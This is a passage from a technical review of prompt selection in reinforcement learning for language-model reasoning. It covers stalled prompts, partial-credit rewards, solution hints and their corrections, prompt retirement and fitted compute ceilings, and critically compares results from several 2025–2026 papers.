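- **Worked solutions.** They fine-tuned the model directly on correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B. It improved on the other prompts but not on the stalled ones.
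- **Related problems.** GPT-5 wrote similar problems and sub-problems for each stalled prompt. The model learned many of the sub-problems, but this helped little with the originals.

Training on easier prompts first did not help either. In longer runs, the reward on some stalled prompts eventually jumped, but accuracy on the validation problems fell at the same time. The model had probably memorized answers, as it had in some of the single-prompt runs.

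Fine-tuning on worked solutions also failed, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning. A model with 0.5 billion parameters may lack the capacity to solve some of these problems. Chen and colleagues found similar results for replay and related problems with the 3B Llama model, which is still small.

### Gradient similarity and lucky answers

Chen and colleagues propose that the model's representations of stalled prompts are flawed. As evidence, they calculated the gradient that makes each prompt's correct answers more likely, then compared these gradients across prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Stalled prompts had much lower similarity to the rest of the dataset, and to one another, than easy prompts did. Training on the rest of the dataset therefore helps little with a stalled prompt.

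They also used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Reasoning on stalled prompts got lower scores, and the gap widened during training. One of these prompts asks for the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least zero. The model reached the correct answer, 32, by describing the region as a square, giving some of its corners negative coordinates, calculating an area of 256 and multiplying by 1/8.

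If many correct answers on stalled prompts are accidents like this one, training on more of them would not help, because each would reinforce a different faulty argument and the pass rate would stay close to the rate of lucky guesses. This would also explain the low gradient similarity, since faulty arguments have little in common. But it doesn't explain why worked solutions from a stronger model failed to help, unless those were often faulty too.

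Chen and colleagues also considered whether the incorrect rollouts in a group cancel the effect of the correct ones. They rejected this explanation because the two kinds of rollout had similar gradients on stalled prompts. Their conclusion depends on whether the measured gradients include the negative sign of an incorrect rollout's advantage. If they don't, similar gradients would make the difference g₊ − g₋ small, and the measurement would support the cancellation explanation.

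They did find higher gradient similarity on difficult prompts in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had gone through mid-training, which is further training on selected text before reinforcement learning. They didn't report whether fewer prompts stalled in these versions, so mid-training is a plausible but undemonstrated remedy.

### A reanalysis of the stalled prompts

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems, using five training runs. It found that the model does improve on the stalled prompts, but slowly. Over 100 optimizer steps, the average reward rose by 0.042 on stalled prompts, 0.112 on hard prompts that Chen and colleagues had classed as learnable, and 0.380 on easy prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the stalled prompts is 0.026 to 0.059, so the improvement on them is unlikely to be due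 to chance.

A prompt can improve at about a third of the rate of learnable prompts and still meet the original definition of unlearnable. For example, a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.02 to 0.06 still counts as unlearnable because it remains below 0.1. The finding that some prompts respond much less to training therefore holds, although the word "unlearnable" is too strong.

The membership of the group is much less certain. Chakma and colleagues started with the 292 prompts that one reference model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. They then varied the rule for excluding prompts without a reward:

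| Exclude a prompt if | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| it got no reward in any one of the five runs | 74 |
| it got no reward in one particular run | 145 to 150 |
| the reference model never solved it in 128 attempts | 181 |
| it got no reward in all five runs | 228 |

The first row is the original method, except that Chen and colleagues used three runs instead of five. (In the main text of the reanalysis, the third rule keeps the prompts with no successes, but the counts in the appendix fit only the reverse, which is the version used here.) Of the 218 prompts that the first rule excludes, the reference model solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts. Many prompts that look unsolvable in a training log can therefore be solved, but only rarely.

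Adding more runs makes the original method stricter instead of more accurate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 after every run will score below 10% in 32 attempts about 93% of the time, so the chance that every run classifies it as unsolved is 79% with three runs and 68% with five. With enough runs, only prompts with a pass rate of practically zero would remain, and the rule about missing rewards would then exclude those too.

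Most of the disagreement between runs comes from measurement. Chakma and colleagues expressed agreement between two sets as the number of prompts in both divided by the number in either. With 32 attempts per prompt, sets from different training runs had an agreement of 0.75. When they tested the *same* model twice, the agreement was only 0.80. They then estimated how agreement depends on the number of attempts:

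| Attempts per prompt | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the data. Chakma and colleagues predicted the agreement at 40 and 64 attempts before measuring it, and it was about 0.03 higher than predicted in both cases, so the projection of 242 may be somewhat too high. The numbers also depend on how many prompts have pass rates near the limit, which varies between models and datasets.

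The hard subset in the MATH experiments was defined using eight attempts per prompt and a 10% limit on the success rate, so a prompt counted as hard only if every attempt failed. If the agreement there was also about 0.63, a second round of eight attempts would have replaced almost a quarter of the subset.

### The gradient gap after matching

Chakma and colleagues also found that unequal sample sizes exaggerate the difference in gradient similarity between easy and stalled prompts. Easy prompts had a median of 65 correct rollouts out of 200, and stalled prompts had eight. An average of eight gradients is much noisier than an average of 65, and noise lowers the similarity. Suppose two prompts have the same true gradient, of length 1, and each rollout adds random noise with an average squared length of 10. The expected similarity is then about 0.87 with 65 rollouts per prompt and 0.44 with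 eight, so sample size alone would make the easy prompts look about twice as similar.

Before any correction, easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to one another as stalled prompts were. With 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of the 71 stalled prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, so the corrected ratio for the other 43, which are harder, is unknown.

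This correction probably overstates the error in the original study. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 rollouts per prompt, five times as many, so their averages were less noisy. In the illustration, that would reduce the spurious ratio from 2 to about 1.2. The remaining gap could come from flawed representations, as Chen and colleagues propose, or from unrelated lucky answers. Chakma and colleagues couldn't test the second possibility because they had not stored the answers from training.

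They tested whether stalled prompts improve slowly only because they get fewer chances to learn. The stalled prompts produced an average of 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for the learnable hard prompts. Per mixed group, the stalled prompts improved about 55% as much as the learnable ones, so fewer chances can explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. In addition, 22% of the stalled prompts had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

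Unreliable labels may do less damage in training than in research on individual prompts. Chakma and colleagues removed hard prompts from the training set using two definitions of "hard". One definition removed 5.0% of the mixed groups and the other removed 27.6%, but with five runs for each, the final accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference that small, so the choice of definition could still have a modest effect.

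## Using prompts that always fail or always succeed

The correctness reward produces no update when a model fails every attempt at a prompt or solves every attempt. Getting a first success on a prompt it always fails can still be worth extra compute or outside help, because the prompt may require exactly the skill the model lacks. The model has little left to learn from prompts it always solves, and the main reason to keep them is to guard against forgetting.

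Prompts that a model always fails are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts, each up to about 16,000 tokens long, on more than half of the *DAPO* training problems.

### Waiting, or sampling more

The simplest option is to keep a failed prompt and try it again once the model has improved. *SRPO* (2025), from Kuaishou, does this with *history resampling*, which removes the prompts on which all 32 rollouts were correct after each pass through the dataset and keeps the rest, including those that failed every time. Qwen2.5-32B trained this way scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The same two-stage training without resampling scored 44.3% and 38.7%, but those results come from a separate comparison of training schedules, so the two sets of scores are not a matched test of resampling. A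 matched test would still not isolate the value of keeping failed prompts, because the method also removes solved ones.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt produces a success sooner, provided the pass rate is above zero. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 700 rollouts give an even chance of at least one success.

Many prompts that look impossible have a low but nonzero pass rate. Qu, Setlur and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. When they tested the same model on these problems again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded. A prompt with exactly that pass rate would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time. Training on only these problems with ordinary reinforcement learning raised the pass rate to 13.6%.

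In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain from plain GRPO on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each. The pass rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%. But training ran for four epochs with 16 rollouts per prompt, so each problem got only 64 attempts. At the initial pass rate, that means an average of less than half a success per problem.

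Encouraging the model to vary its answers more did not help in POPE's experiments. An entropy bonus and looser clipping both made the model's word choices increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding pass@k directly did worse than the ordinary reward, since it also requires the model to succeed occasionally.

### Partial credit

Programming tasks offer a natural way to distinguish failed rollouts from one another, because a program that fails some of its tests may pass others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during its earlier training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, in 128 attempts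 at each.

GRPO with the ordinary reward made no progress on this family. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but that reward leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training that model with the ordinary reward. For about 450 steps, less than 1% of its attempts succeeded. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it had not trained on.

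At 768 rollouts per step, even a success rate of 0.5% produces about four correct programs per step. The partial reward therefore only had to raise the pass rate slightly above zero before the model could learn from the ordinary reward. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial reward slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program passed them all. Training on an easier family first helped only if that family required similar pattern matching. Another family that was about as easy, but based on comparing numbers, did not help.

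The benefit may be much smaller when the model can already solve many of the problems in the dataset. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two rewards on programming tasks. Partial credit sped up early learning and slightly improved final pass@1, but pass@k was lower for larger k. In the main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, only 97 training tasks were solvable under one reward but not the other.

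Giving partial credit on mathematics problems requires intermediate answers that a verifier can check. SCOPE-RL, a method from Liu and colleagues, gets them by asking sub-questions. It first samples eight rollouts on the original problem. If fewer than half succeed, it generates a second group with the sub-questions added to the prompt. Half of the reward for this group depends on how many sub-questions the model answers correctly before its first mistake. The model receives the other half only if it answers every sub-question and the original problem correctly.

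Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% on four mathematics and science benchmarks after this stage of training, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. The model doesn't see the sub-answers, but the sub-questions show it how to break the problem down. The gain could therefore come from this hint, from partial credit or from the second group of rollouts. It also isn't specific to prompts that always fail.

### Starting from part of a solution

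POPE gives the model a much more direct hint, the beginning of a written solution. For each hard problem, the developers try prefixes of several lengths and choose the shortest one from which the model reaches the correct answer at least once before training. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of original problems and copies with the prefix added. Each copy includes an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it.

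The method assumes that a solution exists and that the model can follow it. It also assumes that learning to finish a solution helps the model when it has to start from nothing. All scores below are for problems without hints:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
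| Hard problems and guided copies | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same with guided copies | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The hints helped the model solve more of the hard problems, although ordinary training produced most of the improvement. They helped more when the training set also included a thousand easier problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time or more. Without hints, adding these easier problems nearly stopped progress on the hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute this to *interference*, in which updates that improve performance on easier problems slow learning on harder ones. If the number of training steps stayed the same, some of the loss could also come from training on each hard problem less often.

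They explain the transfer to unguided problems by an overlap in reasoning. A reasoning model often revisits earlier steps, so while it works from a hint it also practices reasoning it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to restate or refer to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as the explanation predicts.

### Correcting for the hint

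The main objection to guided training is that its rollouts don't show what the model does when given the problem alone. The model generates POPE's rollouts itself, but from a prompt that includes a hint. The update raises q, the success rate with the hint, while the developer wants to raise p, the success rate without it. The model could become very good at finishing solutions that it still cannot start without the hint.

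Agrawal and colleagues try to remove this mismatch by changing the weight on each token. Their method, OC-GRPO, begins with the shortest of five prefixes, containing 20 to 100% of the reference solution, that gives at least one success in eight attempts. It generates a group from the guided prompt and computes relative advantages as usual. It then multiplies each token's advantage by

probability of the token given the original prompt / its probability when generated with the hint

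Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already written. A token that was likely only because of the hint gets a small weight, so the model gets little credit for copying the hint.

Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, and four of eight guided rollouts succeed. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the correction uses the probability of the whole rollout, its average is p/q for successes and (1−p)/(1−q) for failures. With advantages that only subtract the mean, this gives:

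| | Correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in the guided group | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average correction | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Average corrected advantage | +0.01 | −0.99 |

Almost all of the positive signal disappears. Agrawal and colleagues present this as appropriate credit, since the model could rarely have produced those successes alone. But it also removes the advantage that the hint was meant to provide. Let S be the gradient of a rollout's log-probability under the original prompt, and let E be an average over the model's unguided rollouts. The exact correction turns the average update into

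E[(r − q)S] = E[rS] − q × E[S] = gradient of p

because E[S] is zero. This is the same average gradient that unguided rollouts give. The hint makes successes more common, and the correction shrinks their weights by the same proportion. This might make the estimate less noisy, but at p = 0 the average gradient is still zero. Agrawal and colleagues argue that failures continue to provide an update when p is close to zero. Individual failures do, but their average gradient approaches zero too, because at that point nearly everything the model can write is a failure.

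The algorithm printed in the paper is less strict, because it corrects each token separately. If a correct rollout has 500 tokens, each 1% less likely without the hint, the exact correction would multiply its advantage by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The printed algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by 0.99, so the rollout keeps most of its credit and the model is still partly trained to succeed with hints. This departure from the theory is probably why the algorithm can learn from problems with a pass rate near zero.

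The experiments compare OC-GRPO with plain GRPO and with Agrawal and colleagues' own version of POPE. "Benchmarks" is the average pass@1 on AIME, Gaokao2023 and OmniMath, and "training" is pass@1 on the hard training problems:

| Model and test | GRPO | POPE | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, benchmarks | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, training | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, benchmarks | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
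| Qwen2.5-3B, training | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, benchmarks | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, training | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

OC-GRPO has the best benchmark average at all three model sizes, but at each size another method solves more of the hard training problems. On the 3B model, OC-GRPO solves barely more of them than GRPO, as one would expect if the correction removes much of the signal from guided successes. Gaokao2023, a test based on the Chinese university entrance examination, accounts for about two-thirds of OC-GRPO's benchmark gain over GRPO on the 7B model and about four-fifths on the smaller ones.

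Two other uncorrected methods, BREAD and PrefixRL, did slightly worse than GRPO on both smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training and use hurts small models. That is plausible, but POPE did better than GRPO at both sizes, and the gaps are at most 1.2 points. Each of these results also comes from a single run, while the 7B results average three.

### Inserted answers and teacher solutions

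The objection is stronger when the group includes an answer the model did not write. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds such an answer in a task where the model chooses which of two descriptions better fits the emotions in a video. If all four sampled choices are wrong, it adds the correct label as a fifth. The correct label gets an advantage of +u and each wrong choice gets −u, where u is 1 minus the model's probability of the correct label. If that probability is 0.2, the advantages are +0.8 and −0.8.

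Adding this step to the rest of their method raised accuracy from 78.9 to 79.8 on ordinary pairs, and from 85.6 to 88.2 on pairs where one description contained a deliberate error. The model can already write both labels, so inserting one doesn't force it to imitate unfamiliar text. But in a mathematics problem, inserting only the reference answer would reward the model for leaving out its reasoning, the same habit that ruined the earlier single-prompt run on a geometry question.

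A full written solution includes the reasoning, but often in a style very different from the model's. When Qu, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned their model on such solutions, its pass rate on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the prefixes, each followed by a correct completion from the model, gave a pass rate of 5.1% and an AIME score of 38.1%. They also tried LUFFY, which uses the written solution as an extra rollout during reinforcement learning, but could not get it to train stably on these problems. These results favor using solutions as hints, at least when people wrote the solutions.

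Solutions from a stronger model may be easier to imitate. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) starts from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the text the student writes. On prompts the student always fails, those scores are mostly negative, so they discourage its mistakes without pointing to a correct solution. For these prompts only, the method therefore adds ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, which is equivalent to giving every token in them an advantage of +1. The argument for departing from the student's own samples here is that they contain no successes to reinforce.

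Sun and colleagues reduced the mismatch by reusing the model's own earlier successes. When a puzzle came up again, they added as many as three of the model's most recent correct programs for that puzzle to the new rollouts. The sudden improvement came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge, probably because an older version of it had written those programs. This kind of replay also needs another source for the first success.

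### Advantages for uniform groups

Some methods assign nonzero advantages to uniform groups without using hints or solutions. RL-ZVP assigns larger advantages where the model's *entropy*, its uncertainty about the next token, is higher. LENS penalizes a wrong answer more if the model was confident in it. SV-Rescue looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to separate correct from incorrect answers, and adjusts the advantages of wrong rollouts according to how well they align with it.

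The gains so far are small. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which introduces SV-Rescue, compares these rules on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three runs each:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.60 ± 0.51 |
| GRPO with SV-Rescue | 78.13 ± 0.93 |
| GRPO with entropy-based advantages | 78.64 ± 0.80 |
| GRPO with both | 78.87 ± 0.59 |

The half-point gain from SV-Rescue alone could easily be due to chance. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), adding RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO that replays prompts raised average scores on language tasks from 28.7 to 29.0 for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 47.4 to 47.5 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

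*Beyond Entropy* (2026) criticizes RL-ZVP because an uncertain token may belong to a mistake as easily as to a good step. The mathematics supports this criticism when a prompt's pass rate is exactly 0 or 1. Entropy depends on the preceding text, not on which token the model then picks, so an advantage based on entropy reinforces whichever token came up. Over many rollouts, these updates largely cancel. At a pass rate of 0.9, an all-correct group gives RL-ZVP some information about which choices lead to success. *Beyond Entropy* instead estimates whether each token is likely to be correct. This method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average when both trained only on groups with zero advantage.

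### Retiring and rechecking solved prompts

Dynamic sampling discards an all-correct group for one step but keeps the prompt. Every visit to the prompt requires a full group of rollouts, but if the model later fails some of them, it can train on that mixed group immediately. Retiring the prompt saves those rollouts, but if the model later loses the ability to solve it, the loss would go undetected.

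With groups of eight, ReNCE retires a prompt after seven or more successes, while the ScaleRL training recipe does so at a pass rate of 0.9 or more. ReNCE loses no training signal on that visit, since its band already rejects such groups, but a single lucky group can remove a prompt permanently. A prompt with p = 0.7 has a 26% chance of seven or more successes at each visit, and a 59% chance of retirement within three visits. With eight rollouts, a limit of 0.9 would require all eight to be correct, which lowers the chance per visit to 6%. SRPO requires 32 correct rollouts, which even a prompt with p = 0.9 achieves only 3% of the time.

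GRESO compromises by occasionally rechecking prompts instead of removing them permanently. Zhang and Stratos considered this approach but chose permanent removal, which they found sufficient in their setting. They did not test retirement separately from the rest of ReNCE or measure whether the model later failed on retired prompts, which leaves no forgetting rate to compare with the rollouts that ReNCE saves. SRPO reports gains in benchmark scores, which would reveal forgetting only if it were widespread. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Bae and colleagues' experiments, where training within the band lost two problems on the easiest level of MATH500.

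Solved prompts may also limit forgetting when the training method applies a KL penalty to them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* finds that this penalty dominated the updates on 190 MATH problems that the model had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. Dropping solved prompts from training removes some of this restraint, except in methods such as SRPO that have no KL penalty.

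Measuring forgetting would take little compute. Eight rollouts on each of 200 retired prompts is 1,600 rollouts, about a fifth of one *DAPO* training step. The developers would need to test the prompts with new rollouts soon after retirement and again later, because the model will score lower on prompts that were retired after a lucky group of rollouts, even if it has forgotten nothing.

Such a sample would detect widespread forgetting but would not repair it on each individual prompt. If a system rechecks a random tenth of its retired prompts each epoch, a prompt whose pass rate has fallen to 0.8 has an 83% chance of failing at least once when it is rechecked. But each prompt is rechecked only once every ten epochs on average, which is longer than many training runs.

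## Training speed and final capability

When papers on prompt selection report that a method trains a model "faster" or "better", they can mean that the model needs fewer gradient updates, fewer rollouts, or less wall-clock time to reach a given accuracy, or that its accuracy levels off at a higher value. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### One invented run on four yardsticks

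Suppose plain GRPO reaches 40% accuracy after 1,000 updates of 512 groups each. Dynamic sampling gets there in 500 updates, but has to generate 2.5 groups for each one it accepts:

| | Plain GRPO | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to reach 40% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Groups generated per update | 512 | 1,280 |
| Groups generated in total | 512,000 | 640,000 |
| Time to reach 40% | 167 hours | 171 hours |
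| Accuracy when training flattens out | 45% | 45% |

Dynamic sampling needs half as many updates as plain sampling but 1.25 times as many rollouts. The times assume that a plain update spends seven minutes on generation and three on training, and that generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. If idle processors absorb some of the extra work, so that generation takes only 1.5 times as long per update, dynamic sampling needs 113 hours and is clearly faster. Both runs end at 45%, but a comparison that stopped after 500 updates would show dynamic sampling ahead and miss that plain sampling later catches up.

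Halving the number of updates saves rollouts only if the method generates fewer than two groups for each one it accepts. The cost formula in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rounds generation rounds up to a whole number, which would give three rounds here and raise the total to 1.5 times as many rollouts. LILO's GRPO run took two-thirds as many steps to reach the same accuracy, but with four times as many rollouts per step, it used about 2.7 times as many rollouts overall.

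### ScaleRL's fitted ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate speed from final level by fitting a curve to each training run. The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, far more than most studies of prompt selection. The curve is

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

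In the fit for ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, A = 0.61 describes the final level of performance, while B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 describe how efficiently training approaches it. With these values, an 8-billion-parameter model would make 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000. With B = 1 and the same C_mid, it would make only 86% by 16,000.

Two kinds of selection each raised the fitted performance ceiling in short runs of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, with 48 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt. Zero-variance filtering leaves groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward out of the loss average, without replacing them. The other method permanently retires a prompt once its recorded pass rate reaches 0.9.

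The result for filtering is hard to explain, because filtering without refilling changes only the number the gradient is divided by, and AdamW should largely cancel that change. Retirement has a more direct effect, because it moves rollouts from prompts the model has nearly mastered to other prompts. But it had little time to make a difference, since it changes nothing until the second pass through the dataset and a run of 4,000 GPU-hours covers only about two and a half passes.

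Such short runs are also a weak basis for estimating a ceiling. The fits exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when rewards rise too quickly to follow the curve, and the developers tested the model every 100 steps. Each fit therefore estimates three parameters from about 17 measurements, all taken when ScaleRL would still have had at least 30% of its gain to come.

In longer runs, zero-variance filtering no longer gave a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues started from the full recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The version without zero-variance filtering had a ceiling within 0.02 of the others. They conclude that the individual choices mostly affect efficiency. They list no such run without retirement, so the claim that retirement raises the ceiling still depends on the short experiment. The paper's abstract lists data curricula among the details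 that mainly change efficiency.

The margin of 0.02 comes from three repeats of the ScaleRL run, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. This improves on most of the studies described so far, which have no repeats, but three runs of one stable recipe give only a rough margin. A true gain of one or two percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Khatri and colleagues say they can't readily put a margin on B, which makes small differences in efficiency hard to judge.

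They did not test dynamic sampling with refilling because they expected it to act much like a larger batch, which agrees with the earlier derivation. In their batch-size experiments, increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 and moved the halfway point from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours. If refilling works the same way, it could also raise the final level, but an ordinary larger batch could do the same.

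All of this assumes that a sigmoid is the right curve. The best support comes from a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which closely followed a prediction made from its first 50,000. A power law fitted to the same first half, excluding the earliest part, gave an implausible ceiling of 1.0, while the sigmoid gave 0.645. Other studies found ceilings much harder to estimate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid fitted to MATH500 scores has a ceiling of exactly 1.000, and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, which has no ceiling, fits almost as well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had enough data to determine the full sigmoid only for its smallest models, which have 20 million parameters.

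### Spending a fixed number of rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, fixed the total number of rollouts, which is the product of prompts per update, rollouts per prompt and number of updates, and studied how best to balance the three. They sorted mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them in 16 attempts. The "easy" set has 6,000 problems with success rates from 0.3 to 0.6, which is close to what a pass-rate band would select. The "hard" set has 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once.

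On both sets, the best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the total budget and then leveled off. With 32 prompts per update, it leveled off at 512 rollouts on the easy set, and raising the number to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set it leveled off sooner, and groups of 512 rollouts ended with a lower reward than smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many hard problems that the model still fails on every attempt. Large groups use many rollouts on those problems, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems that the model has begun to solve.

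At a pass rate of 0.45, 99% of groups of eight already contain both successes and failures, so avoiding uniform groups can't explain why such large groups work better on the easy set, at least at first. But once the pass rate reaches 0.99, only 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, compared with 99% of groups of 512, so very large groups may let the model keep learning from its few remaining errors.

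On the easy set, larger groups were most useful for raising *worst@4*, the share of problems that the model gets right in all four attempts. On the hard set, they were most useful for raising *pass@4*, the share that it gets right at least once in four attempts. How a developer should divide a fixed budget therefore depends on whether the goal is reliable answers or the widest range of solvable problems.

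When the total batch size is fixed, using more rollouts per prompt means using fewer prompts. On the easy set, many prompts worked best when there were few updates, and the best split shifted towards more rollouts per prompt as the number of updates grew. The hard set showed no such steady trend. Varying the rollouts per prompt changed the reward by 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, while varying the number of prompts changed it by about 2% on either set. ScaleRL's ceilings hardly depended on this split, but Khatri and colleagues tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt.

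*IsoCompute Playbook* also tests zero-variance filtering on hard prompts. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus still act on uniform groups, where every response gets the same reward, and on the hard set most groups of 16 are uniform failures at the start. With both terms on, the model's word choices grew increasingly random and training became unstable. Filtering uniform groups out of these terms as well reduced the instability but did not remove it, because entropy still rose sharply when a rare success appeared. Dropping both terms gave the steadiest training and a higher reward.

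The final recipe for hard prompts therefore has no KL penalty, entropy bonus or filter. Without the KL and entropy terms, the filter would have changed little except the divisor. The experiment is evidence that filtering can limit the damage from badly chosen regularization, but it doesn't measure whether filtering speeds up a run that is already stable.

With only 500 training problems, groups of 512 responses per problem led to overfitting, and groups of 256 did best. A strict offline filter could therefore lower final performance by leaving too few problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times made it much worse at easier ones. Using easy problems for half of the training set largely prevented this, with only a small loss on the hard ones.

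### Whether the lead survives longer training

*Goldilocks RL* has the longest comparisons with a plain GRPO baseline. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicts how much the rewards on each candidate problem will vary, and the system mostly trains on the problems with the highest predictions. The candidates come from a collection of more than three million mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems from that collection. The last column shows how many fewer updates Goldilocks needed to match GRPO's final accuracy:

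| Model | Updates | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Fewer updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 40,000 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13,400 | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21,000 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 16,000 | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 49% |

The comparison is unusually fair. Every method used eight GPUs, but those that predict difficulty had one fewer for training, so their batches were seven-eighths as large. For Qwen2.5-7B, 49% fewer updates therefore means about 56% fewer rollouts, and that model also matched GRPO in less elapsed time. The learning rate and batch size were tuned using plain GRPO, which should favor the baseline if anything.

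The lead was still 2.7 to 4.3 points after 13,400 to 40,000 updates, so it lasted beyond early training. It may not be permanent, because the comparison ended at a set number of updates rather than when both curves had flattened. The learned predictor PCL finished below plain GRPO on four of the five models, so choosing prompts with a poor predictor can evidently be worse than choosing them at random.

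Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to predict. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) found in *Manifold Bandits* that prioritizing problems by difficulty alone was not enough for strong test results.

In other experiments, only training speed improved. *GanitLLM* (2026) trained models on Bengali mathematics problems, either shuffled or ordered by difficulty. The ordered runs reached their best checkpoint 3.8 to 5.6 times sooner, in one case at step 600 instead of 2,300, but final accuracy was nearly identical. *Actor-Curator* (2026) reports higher peak scores than uniform sampling for two 3-billion-parameter models, but only within the first 100 steps, which is too short a run to show whether the method improved final capability or only sped up training.

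Tests of easy-to-hard schedules on logic tasks have given conflicting results even on training speed. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over uniform sampling at the same compute across models and datasets. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found a large advantage, with three runs at each depth of reasoning. The training required grew as a power of that depth, with an exponent of 1.33 for a curriculum, 1.70 for uniform sampling and 2.36 for difficult problems only. If the fits hold, doubling the depth multiplies the training required by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1, respectively. A schedule may matter most when the target problems require such deep reasoning that the model would otherwise take a long time to find a useful approach.

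### Time saved against dynamic sampling

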